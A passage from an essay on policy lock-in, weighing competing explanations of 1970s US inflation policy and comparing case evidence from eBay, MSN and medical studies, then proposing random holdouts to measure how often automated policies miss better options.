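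Other accounts of 1970s policy give a role to different beliefs. Orphanides argued that officials overestimated how far the economy was below its capacity, so policy looked tighter to them than it was. That error came from poor measurement of a changing economy, which is closer to drift with late correction than to lock-in. Romer and Romer (2002) read policymakers' statements and concluded that by the early 1970s most had given up the idea of a permanent trade-off between inflation and unemployment, but many had come to doubt that a weak economy would bring inflation down. That doubt could also have gone untested, since officials who expected little benefit from tight policy would not keep it up long enough to see whether it worked.

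Clarida, Galí and Gertler (2000) estimated that before 1979 the Federal Reserve raised interest rates by less than the rise in expected inflation, which lowered the real cost of borrowing. Their estimate does not show whether ignorance, politics or something else caused this mistake. Sims and Zha (2006) put more weight on luck. In the statistical model that best fit their data, the size of economic shocks changed over time but the policy rule did not, and the 1970s did bring two large jumps in the price of oil.

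Sargent's reading coherently explains how the error could have lasted while the true relation stayed the same. But the explanations overlap, and a single rise and fall in inflation isn't enough to determine how much each contributed. This case is weaker evidence than eBay's that lock-in occurs, though the losses may have been far larger.

### How common is it?

None of the five cases contains the whole sequence from the shop example, in which a model starts out right, the world drifts, an untried action becomes the best, and someone later measures the loss. The eBay case has the best measurement of a false success but little evidence of drift. The best measurement of drift comes from MSN, whose system was still testing. The medical studies come closest to showing a policy that prevents its own errors from being detected at scale, but their data can't establish how many patients it affected.

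The cases also can't show how common lock-in is. Researchers and companies tend to test a policy when somebody already suspects it, and a surprising failure attracts more attention than a test that finds nothing wrong. Both tendencies would inflate an estimate, while the omission of locked-in systems that nobody has tested would lower it. The cases don't show which effect is larger.

A firm with 200 automated policies could estimate how often an alternative would beat its current choice by keeping a small random holdout in every policy, whether or not the policy looked doubtful. The estimate would apply only to that firm and to the alternatives it tested. MSN's random draws had the same limit. They covered only the few dozen articles that the editors had already selected, so a story the editors left out could not appear, however many readers would have opened it.
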